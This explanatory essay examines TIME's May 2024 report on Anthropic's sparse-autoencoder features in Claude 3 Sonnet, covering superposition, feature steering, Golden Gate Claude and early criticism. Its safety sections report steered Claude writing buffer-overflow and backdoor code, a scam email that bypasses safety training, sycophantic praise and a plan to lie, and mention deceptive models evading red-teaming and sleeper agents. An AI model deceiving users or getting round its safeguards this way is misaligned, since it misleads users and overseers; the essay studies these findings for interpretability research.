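# TIME's May 2024 report on Anthropic's look inside Claude 3 Sonnet

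## The TIME article of 21 May 2024 and the problem it described

On 21 May 2024 the American news magazine TIME published *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work. A New Discovery Could Change That*, an article of about 1,000 words by its correspondent Billy Perrigo. It covered an announcement made the same day by Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude chatbots. Anthropic's researchers had identified millions of "features", internal patterns that each correspond to one concept, inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was then selling. Perrigo's main point was that developers of modern AI cannot explain how it works, which makes it hard for them to know whether it is safe, and that Anthropic had found a way of looking inside that might eventually help. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a long technical paper by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) that Anthropic put online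 that day, sets out the full results. The work belongs to interpretability, the branch of research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

### Why developers cannot read a trained network

Perrigo began with the phrase "black box", the usual name for a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software and can look them up, but AI developers write no such rules for a system like Claude. They set up a neural network, a large web of simple computing units called neurons, and feed it enormous quantities of text. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the network's internal settings, called parameters, until the network does its task well. "We grow them, rather than create them directly," Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who heads its interpretability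 team, told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a longer profile of the company from about the same time.

Each neuron takes in numbers from elsewhere in the network, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the results and passes on a single number. That number is the neuron's activation for the current input, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. In a summary of its 2023 research, Anthropic wrote that its staff "understand the math of the trained network exactly" but not why the math results in the behaviour they see. Quanta Magazine (2025) compared this to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, but still no explanation, since nobody can use the numbers to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. The headline is therefore right that researchers lack understanding, in that they mostly cannot say what a given number stands for,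 but it is too strong about the mechanism, because they can compute every number in the network.

Perrigo's account of neurons is a little loose, though his argument doesn't depend on it. He described neural networks as billions of neurons "represented as decimal-point numbers", and wrote that Claude Sonnet has billions of neurons. The decimal numbers are parameters and activations, and a neuron is the unit that computes with them. A large model has far fewer neurons than parameters, because each neuron has thousands of parameters. Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size, so the figure did not come from their paper, and Perrigo was probably thinking of parameters.

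### Why one neuron fires for unrelated concepts

The obvious way to read a network, one neuron at a time, mostly fails in language models because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Perrigo quoted Anthropic's illustration of a neuron that might fire for semicolons in computer code, for burritos and for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes two documented cases. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one fires, an observer cannot tell which of these things it is responding to. Some neurons are easier to interpret, such as the curve detectors in an image classifier that *Toy Models of Superposition*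 (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to.

Perrigo did not go into the reason, but a leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. The activations of a group of neurons form a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. Elhage and colleagues suppose that each concept has its own direction in this space, called a feature, and that the network's state at any moment is the sum of the arrows for the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

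A language model presumably needs many more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, not every concept can then have its own neuron. A network can still represent the extra concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, they interfere, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference stays low if features are sparse, and most are, since most concepts are absent from most inputs.

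Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a small network that they trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions.

- With all five features present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest.
- At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions.
- At 90% it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

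Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. This error matters little as long as neighbouring features rarely occur together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review published the month before the TIME article, likens polysemantic networks in general to compressed copies of much larger imaginary networks in which every neuron has a single meaning.

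It was and still is less certain how far this holds for a model like Claude. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy examples. They also considered three definitions of a feature without committing to any. Templeton and colleagues found the theory useful in practice but acknowledged that it "still isn't that tested".

Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent the problem by training networks in which very few neurons could fire at once, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A network with a single on/off neuron shows why. Suppose there are four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its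 average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. After this, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build language models whose neurons each represented one feature, and worked on decoding ordinary models after training.

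### Looking across many neurons

To get around the problem, Perrigo wrote, Olah's team "zoomed out" and looked for groups of neurons that fire together in response to one concept. More precisely, each group is a weighted pattern across many neurons, called a feature. Every neuron takes part in many patterns, so a feature is not a separate patch of the network in the way that the visual cortex is a patch of the brain. Anthropic offered a better analogy in its announcement of the Claude 3 Sonnet results. Just as letters combine into words and words into sentences, neurons combine into features and features into the model's internal state at a given moment. The technique for finding features is called dictionary learning.

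Anthropic had first reported success with it in October 2023, on about the simplest language model that still has the problem. Bricken and colleagues took a network with one layer and 512 neurons, recorded its activations on 8 billion samples, and broke them down into features, focusing on a run that produced 4,096. Some features represented DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, and most of these could not be found by inspecting neurons one by one. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. But the model was too simple to be of practical use, and it was unclear whether the technique would work on one that people did use. Anthropic wrote at the time that the next big obstacle was engineering rather than science.

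The news in TIME was that Anthropic had applied dictionary learning to a commercial model many orders of magnitude larger than the one from October, and had found features that people could recognise. The technique itself was decades old, and had already been used on language models before May 2024.

### The black box and the brain scan

Perrigo's opening was already familiar. MIT Technology Review had published *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) in March. The New York Times report on the same Anthropic announcement, which a Malaysian newspaper reprinted as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024), also began by observing that nobody really knows how these systems work, including the people who build them. Anthropic's announcement opened by describing models as black boxes, then asked how anyone could trust a model without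 knowing how it works. Perrigo's second paragraph puts nearly the same question to the reader, so the article repeats both the company's statement of the problem and its news of a solution. The problem was real, and a year later Anthropic was still telling Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that understanding how AI works was "an urgent issue to solve".

Still, something can be safe even if nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors have long used anaesthetics without a full account of their mechanism, relying on trials and experience. The black-box argument needs a reason why trials are not enough for AI, and Perrigo gave one in his sixth paragraph. Researchers had mostly studied the risks of new models by chatting with them. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke a model into toxic or dangerous answers so that the developer can add safeguards before release. Red-teaming does not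 help against a model clever enough to deceive its makers about what it can do until it can escape their control, because such a model could give the same answers under test as a safe one. Perrigo called this risk "more speculative" and attributed the worry to "some AI researchers", which was fair in May 2024.

Olah's first remark in the article answers this worry. He said that with real understanding, "we might be able to say when these models actually are safe" and when they only appear to be, but that getting there "would require a lot of progress". He was describing what future research might make possible. He did not say that the features in Claude 3 Sonnet could tell a safe model from a deceptive one.

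Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went somewhat further. Researchers could now intervene on the model, and he thought this suggested the beginnings of "what you might call an X-ray, or an MRI". He wanted to study the model as an object, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone". That was a wish, but his first statement was a claim about progress, and the evidence he gave for it fits the metaphor badly. An X-ray shows what is there without changing it, whereas Anthropic's researchers had strengthened or suppressed particular features and watched the output change, which is closer to stimulating a brain than to scanning one. Such experiments are good evidence that a feature affects behaviour, but they do not show that researchers have a complete account of the model or could use it to recognise deception.

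The comparison with medicine understates the method in one respect. As Anthropic had pointed out in 2023, researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network at once and silence or stimulate any of them, which no hospital scanner allows. The weak point is interpretation, because radiologists can compare a new scan with decades of images of healthy and sick patients, and nobody had a comparable record for language models. Perrigo seems to have noticed how much the explanation depended on the imagery. In the longer profile he repeated Amodei's brain-scan line, and near the end he remarked that Anthropic's employees "trade in metaphors", listing brain scanners first.

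The article ends with another quotation from Olah. He said that interpretability had historically been "on its own island" and that its hoped-for connection with AI safety had "seemed far off", but that he no longer thought this was true. This is the boldest of the quoted statements because it is about the present. It is still a judgement about the state of the field, in which he thought the link with safety work had come within reach. Perrigo introduces the quotation with a stronger claim, writing that Olah sees the research as a breakthrough that "proves the utility" of interpretability to AI safety, though Olah does not claim proof in the quoted words.

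### Sources, caveats and ownership

The article quotes only two Anthropic executives and the company's written summary. No outside researcher comments on whether the result was new, sound or important. Perrigo identified Olah as the person "who led the research". Olah did head the team, but "Scaling Monosemanticity", the paper reporting the research, lists Adly Templeton and Tom Conerly as equal first contributors and Tom Henighan as the corresponding author. It credits Olah with, among other things, guiding parts of the analysis and writing the introduction and discussion.

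The order of the material favours the hopeful reading. Of the article's fourteen paragraphs, the fourth describes the unsafe-code experiment and the fifth lists features for bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation. Apart from Olah's own proviso, the first caveat comes in the ninth, where Perrigo noted that the research was at an early stage before turning to the prospect of preventing jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's safeguards. The more serious reservations are in the thirteenth: Anthropic had found only a fraction of the features, finding them all would cost too much, and nobody had yet shown that manipulating them reliably makes a model safer. Perrigo reported all of this accurately, but a reader who stopped halfway would have missed nearly all the caveats.

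The article of 21 May also omits that Salesforce, the software company whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns TIME, had invested in Anthropic. Perrigo disclosed this in a parenthesis in the longer profile, and Anthropic named Salesforce Ventures among the investors when it announced a $450 million funding round. A brief disclosure would have been worthwhile in an article that quotes only Anthropic's own people, though its absence is not evidence that the investment affected the reporting.

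## How Anthropic found features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including the Golden Gate Bridge

The researchers ran text through Claude 3 Sonnet, recorded the numbers passing through the middle of the network, and trained a second, much simpler network to rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few recurring patterns. The second network is called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, and the patterns, which Perrigo described as groups of neurons, are called features.

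This is a form of dictionary learning. An algorithm learns a large set of patterns, called a "dictionary", from the data, and a few of them should be enough to rebuild any one item. Templeton and colleagues trace the approach to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who in 1997 modelled the brain's visual neurons as the patterns underlying natural images. Anthropic instead treated the model's neural activity as the data and the features as the patterns to find.

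### From activations to features

Claude processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Templeton and colleagues recorded this list halfway through the layers, where they expected to find interesting abstract concepts. The list is shorter than a layer's list of neuron activations, so the work took less computation. It also holds the sum of everything earlier layers have added, so a concept that several layers build up still appears in one place. Strictly speaking, a feature here is a pattern across the entries of the residual stream, although Perrigo and Anthropic's announcement both described it as a combination of neurons.

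Call the recorded list x. It has D numbers, and the researchers rescaled the data so that the squared length of x is D on average. The SAE's encoder works out how strongly each feature is present:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here i numbers the features from 1 to F, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. For each feature, the encoder has a list of D learned weights, eᵢ, and eᵢ · x means multiplying each number in x by the matching weight and adding up the results. The learned constant aᵢ is then added to that sum. ReLU turns negative results into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a feature's sum is 3 and its constant is −2, the activation is 1. If the sum is 1 instead, the activation is 0 and the feature is off.

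The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the activations:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The reconstruction is x̂, b is a list of D learned constants, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, also a list of D learned numbers. Σᵢ means the sum over all F features, though only the active ones contribute.

Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

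L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers pictured as an arrow. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature and is scaled by λ, which the researchers set to 5. Without ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

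A simple case shows how the penalty switches features off. Suppose the only feature present has a direction of length 1 and strength a. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ at 5, the penalty removes any feature weaker than 2.5, as intended, but it also makes every stronger feature come out 2.5 too weak. Researchers call this side effect shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed that it significantly harmed the results.

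### Three dictionaries

The team trained three SAEs of different sizes on the same layer. In trial runs, the loss had fallen roughly as a power law as computing power increased, and the team used this trend to decide how long to train the largest SAE.

| SAE | Features | Dead | Alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

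A feature counted as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, most features in the largest SAE were dead. It was eight times the size of the 4M version but had only a little over four times as many live features. Some of the dead features may represent rare concepts, since a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would probably be missing from a sample of 10 million. Perrigo's "millions of features" is correct whether or not dead features are included, but the relevant figure for the largest SAE is the roughly 12 million live features, not the full 34 million.

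Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in each of the three SAEs. In the largest, this was at most one live feature in 40,000, or 0.0025%. The SAEs still accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so their squared error was at most 35% of the activations' total variation around their average. The remainder is not necessarily noise. Templeton and colleagues point to work by Wes Gurnee, who found that removing this remainder from a model had interesting effects.

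### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

An SAE produces numbered features without names, so researchers work out what each one means from the text that activates it. Feature 31,164,353 of the largest SAE is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" because the passages that activated it most strongly were essentially all references to the bridge. Other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments activated it more weakly. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a later information sheet for businesses, also mentions red suspension bridges.

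To check the label, the researchers took about 1,000 activations of the feature and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, to score how well the label fitted the text:

- 0 if the label was irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1 if it was related to the passage but not to the words near the activation, or only vaguely related
- 2 if it was loosely related to the activating words, or related to text near them
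- 3 if it cleanly identified the activating words

Opus rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the label, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. They were not very worried about the lower scores for weak activations, because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

This test measures whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. Measuring whether the feature activates whenever the bridge is present is harder, because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English in brackets. In every case, this feature had the highest average activation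 of any feature. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, though the team had trained the SAE only on text. These results are better evidence than the English passages that the feature tracks the bridge itself and not just the spelling of its name. But such a small sample of encyclopaedia sentences cannot show how often the feature misses passing allusions to the bridge.

Features separated by a small angle, meaning they point in similar directions, tend to have related meanings. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. Anthropic also listed the governor of California, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* among the neighbours. Larger SAEs divide concepts more finely.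 A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the 4M version and eleven in the largest, so the number of features depends partly on the chosen resolution and isn't a count of something fixed inside Claude.

### Steering

Passages that activate a feature show only a correlation. To find out whether a feature affects what Claude writes, the researchers fixed it at a chosen value while the model was running, which they called feature steering or clamping. They did the following at every token:

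1. Run the model up to the middle layer and take the list x.
2. Use the SAE to split x into the reconstruction x̂ and the leftover error, x − x̂.
3. Set the chosen feature's activation to a fixed value c, keep the other features as they are, and recompute the reconstruction.
4. Add the error back and run the remaining layers on the result.

Only one term of the sum changes, so the new list is x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ. On text unrelated to the bridge, fᵢ(x) is normally zero, so steering adds c times the bridge direction. If the error were left out, the model would also lose whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and a change in its answers might come from that loss.

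Templeton and colleagues expressed c as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data, and typically tried values from −10 to 10. At extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Interesting results typically required values outside the feature's natural range. The researchers suspected this was because related features usually activate together, and they were changing only one.

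When asked about its physical form, Claude normally says that it is an AI and has none. When the researchers set the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that its physical form was "the iconic bridge itself". The researchers had named the feature from texts about the bridge, and the question did not mention a bridge, so this is a real test of the label, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

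The researchers tested a feature for errors in code in more detail. This feature is different from the "unsafe code" feature in Perrigo's article. It activated when a variable called "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not when the same misspelling appeared in walking directions in English. It also activated at division by zero. When the researchers set the feature to 3 times its maximum, Claude made up an error message for code that worked. At −5 times, it gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug. The feature therefore seems to represent something like "this code is wrong", and raising or lowering it changes Claude's predictions.

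One simpler way to get a steering direction is to take the average activations on one or two examples of a concept and subtract the average on examples without it. Templeton and colleagues tried this in seven cases where feature steering had worked. The simpler method did about as well in two cases and failed in five, but they noted that with more examples it might match or beat the features.

### Golden Gate Claude

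Within three days of publishing the paper, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet on its website under the name "Golden Gate Claude". When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In his blog post *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included baked bricks and a gallon of seawater. Anthropic took the model down after about 24 hours.

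Anthropic produced the demo by steering, which changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the input text and the parameters alone. It stressed that this was different from telling Claude to pretend, as a system prompt does by adding text to every input. Steering also differs from fine-tuning, which uses extra training data to change the model's parameters and which Anthropic described as making a new black box to adjust the old one. The distinction is accurate, and it is why the demo was relevant to interpretability, since a prompt could have produced the same jokes without anyone knowing where the model represented the bridge.

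Anthropic also called the change "precise" and "surgical". Those words fit the intervention, which altered one feature out of millions, but not its effects, which spread to almost every answer and ruined the recipe. The demo also produced no measurements. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering*, published in October 2024, described the company's earlier steering experiments as qualitative.

### The bridge in the TIME article

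The TIME article never describes the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the best-known example from the research. The article came out on the day of the paper, before the demo, but Anthropic's announcement already included the feature, and VentureBeat published *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* the same day. Perrigo used the unsafe-code feature as his example, a sensible choice for an article about safety. He mentions the bridge only in a quotation about the problem the research addressed, that a neuron that fires for the bridge might also fire for semicolons and burritos.

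Perrigo credited the quotation to Anthropic's "summary of the research", but it does not appear in the announcement on Anthropic's website. He also quoted a sentence from a summary that called the manipulation of features "a promising avenue" for safety, and that sentence is missing from the announcement too. The most likely source is a separate policy memo. The announcement ends with a link to one, and Templeton and colleagues thank Anthropic's policy team for help with a "policy 2-pager". Gizmodo also quoted "a memo on its findings" in words that are not in the announcement. A shared memo would explain both outlets' quotations, though the evidence is circumstantial.

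### Features compared with neurons

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a favorable example. Templeton and colleagues chose it and three others for their first tests because these features had straightforward meanings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024) that selection effects were "an obvious danger". Features chosen at random are more representative.

Neurons in earlier layers write into the residual stream, so the SAE might have merely rediscovered individual neurons, which researchers could have inspected directly. To check, the researchers compared the activations of a random subset of features from the smallest SAE with those of every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which means it accounted for at most 9% of the variation in the feature. The researchers also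 looked at a random set of features beside their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

The team also tested whether features were easier to understand than neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each of 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the explanation to predict activations on text it had not seen. It did significantly better on the features. Random features also scored higher than neurons from the previous layer on the 0 to 3 scale. Because the features were chosen at random, these comparisons answer part of the complaint about selection. They show only an average difference, so some features may still lack a clear meaning.

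### What the dictionary missed

Templeton and colleagues also asked how many of the concepts Claude knows had their own feature. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five features that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to that concept.

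Claude could list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it came up. The team checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 of each. An SAE with N live features had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in N tokens. For the largest SAE, that means about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion, so the compute needed, which depends on the number of features multiplied by the length of training, would rise with roughly the square of the number of features.

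A borough without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction, because Claude can combine broader features. Templeton and colleagues gave the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. A search of the dictionary for a "New York City" feature would then find nothing, even though the model was using the concept.

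## The article's safety claims compared with the paper, and the first critics

Perrigo's safety claims depend mostly on the paper's discussion of "safety-relevant features", meaning features plausibly connected to ways AI could cause harm. Templeton and colleagues warned there that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. Perrigo included a similar caveat, but some of his claims go beyond what the experiments support.

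### Unsafe code

In his main example, stimulating the "unsafe code" feature made Claude write code with an exploitable bug, and suppressing it made Claude write harmless code.

The first half is accurate. The test was a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. The text has 13 characters, but C adds a zero byte to mark the end, so the copy needs 14 bytes. Claude's normal version reserves the text's length plus one, copies the text, prints it and releases the memory. When Templeton and colleagues set the feature to 5 times its maximum, Claude left out the "plus one", so the program reserves 13 bytes but writes 14. The last byte lands outside the reserved space. This is a buffer overflow, a kind of bug that attackers can sometimes use to corrupt data or take over a program. The steered version also never releases the memory, a mistake that would gradually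 use up memory in a long-running program.

The paper's text does not support the second half. The researchers describe no run in which they turned this feature down, and Claude's normal output was already safe, so suppressing the feature would have fixed nothing. They did turn down the separate code-error feature, and in one run Claude rewrote a faulty function correctly, though this depended on small details of the prompt. Perrigo may have merged the two experiments, or Anthropic may have told him about a test it did not publish.

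The researchers also found a feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. When they amplified it, Claude wrote a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input there, with a variable named "socket_backdoor". The same feature activated on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Templeton and colleagues saw some cause for optimism in features that respond to both discussions and concrete examples of a danger. If an SAE learns from texts that discuss a threat, its features might also detect actual instances of it.

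### Suppressing harmful features

Perrigo went on to say that the researchers could alter Claude's behaviour by suppressing features for bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation. The paper's text gives no example of this for any of the four. Nearly all its safety examples amplify a feature:

| Feature | Setting (multiple of maximum) | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | 5 | Completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and "her", and said that nursing had historically been female-dominated |
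| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Hailed a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" as an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, while "thinking out loud" in writing, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for $1,000,000, after normally refusing to ask for money |
| AI assistant | −2 | Said that it was a person |

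These examples are good evidence that the features can cause the behaviour, but they don't show that changing features can make a model safer. Setting a feature to zero can help only when the feature is active and contributing to the harm. Even then, other features may have the same effect. The researchers suspected, for instance, that Claude had many features for different kinds of coding error.

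Suppressing a feature linked to harm might even make Claude less safe. When a user asks how to make methamphetamine, Claude starts its answer with "I cannot". Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the word "cannot", and the largest contribution came from a general harm feature, which activates on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. Claude apparently uses this feature to recognise requests it should refuse, so turning it down could weaken the refusal, though the researchers did not report trying this.

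An active feature also does not show what a model intends. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for AI escaping human control, for ghosts and for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. The researchers warned against treating this as evidence of malicious goals. A feature for harmful AI might, for example, activate when Claude explains that Anthropic trained it to be harmless.

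In one of the paper's examples, steering did make Claude more honest, but here too the researchers amplified a feature. They asked Claude to forget a word. A language model cannot delete text from the conversation it is processing, yet Claude normally claimed to have complied. Just before its final answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also worked.

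Mowshowitz at first found the example odd, since Claude was only playing along with the user, but came to agree with a commentator known as Davidad that the normal answer was dishonest. A more serious limitation is that the researchers knew in advance that the answer was false and had picked a prompt that reliably produced it. Perrigo worried about deceptions that a model's makers have not noticed, and this single prompt does not show whether features would expose those.

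### Jailbreaks, cost and credit

Perrigo reported, citing Anthropic, that suppressing certain features "may" make it possible to prevent jailbreaks. He was right to present this as a possibility, because the paper leaves the question of which features activate during a jailbreak to future research. The published experiments mostly suggest that manipulating features can weaken safeguards, since amplifying the scam-email feature bypassed Claude's safety training without any trick in the prompt. Mowshowitz called this technique, known as steering, a potential "super-jailbreak" for anyone with access to a model's internals.

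The paper supports the article's claim about cost. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Claude had. They had studied only one layer. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, imagined a model with 100 layers, where researchers would have to do the same work 100 times. Templeton and colleagues suggested designing SAEs that need less computation or can learn rare features from less data. Perrigo's figure of "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars" does not come from the paper. It seems to be the cost of training Claude, in which case finding every feature would cost more.

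According to the paper's contribution statement, Henighan led the dictionary learning project, Shan Carter managed the interpretability team, and Olah provided "high-level research guidance". Jack Lindsey led the steering experiments, which produced most of the safety findings reported in the article.

### Casper's predictions and the charge of safety washing

The sharpest early criticism appeared on the day of publication, in Stephen Casper's blog post *EIS XIII* (2024). On 5 May, Casper, an AI safety researcher, had made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. Mowshowitz reproduced them with their probabilities:

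| Prediction | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People look at the inputs that activate features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers steer the model with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example demonstrates some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered | 25% | No |
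| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Running a model through its SAE removes unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No |
| High reconstruction error reveals anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| Researchers train the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Researchers fix a new flaw that the SAE's training data did not cover | 5% | No |
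| Researchers make arbitrary edits, not just ones suggested by the features they found | 5% | No |

Everything he had thought likely happened, and nothing else did. He still judged that the paper had fallen short of his expectations. For each prediction with probability p, he added 1 − p if it came true and subtracted p if it did not:

0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.74

Casper's probabilities implied 3.74 successes on average, and he counted three. If the ten outcomes were independent, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about one, so the score is weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. Which outcomes occurred is more informative. By Casper's account, earlier interpretability papers had already achieved all three, whereas most of the other seven would have shown that SAEs could compete with existing tools or solve a harder problem.

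Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments", but he was beginning to suspect that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. He used the term to mean invoking safety to win credit with the media, the public and governments. He objected to sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", the lack of peer review and the omission of earlier research on interpretability illusions. He also blamed Anthropic's publicity for misconceptions. After its 2023 paper, a viral post announced that the "hard problem" of interpretability was solved, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem.

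Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the firm was lying to governments and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype. Casper agreed that Olah's team had been open about how much remained to be done, but still thought its broad claims contributed to the misunderstanding. One commenter on *EIS XIII* defended the paper, arguing that independent researchers could run many of the missing experiments but could not test whether the method worked on a model of Claude's size. Others thought the excitement on Twitter went beyond what the results supported. One of them asked whether turning down a sycophancy feature would improve Claude's score on a standard sycophancy test. Perrigo's claims about suppression needed that kind of evidence.

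Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard by asking whether the technique beat the alternatives, when Anthropic was asking whether it worked and what it could do. Joseph Bloom similarly replied to Burget that the aim was scale, so it was unproductive to complain that the paper had not proved interpretability useful. Mowshowitz was confident that the safety team sincerely wanted to make progress on safety, but agreed that Anthropic's overall presentation encouraged people to overestimate the results. One of the paper's authors had assured him that the examples were not cherry-picked, and Anthropic had published 3,000 random features for readers to inspect.

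Casper was right that Anthropic had not shown SAEs to be competitive, and the paper's one comparison with a simpler method did not settle whether they were. His case that the paper was safety washing is weaker, because Anthropic openly said there that it had not shown any feature to be useful for safety.

### Simpler ways to detect and steer

Researchers already had tools that needed less compute than an SAE. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen concept in a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the concept is probably present. Researchers can also steer a model without an SAE by adding a steering vector to its activations, such as the difference between the average activations with and without a concept.

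In the seven cases that Templeton and colleagues compared, such vectors matched the features for gender bias and agreement but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The researchers had picked only cases in which feature steering worked, so the comparison could not show vectors succeeding where features failed. It also left out vectors and probes built from hundreds of examples. Other Anthropic researchers had already identified probe directions that predicted harmful behaviour in "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Such behaviour is close to the hidden danger that Perrigo described. How the new features related to those probes remained an open question.

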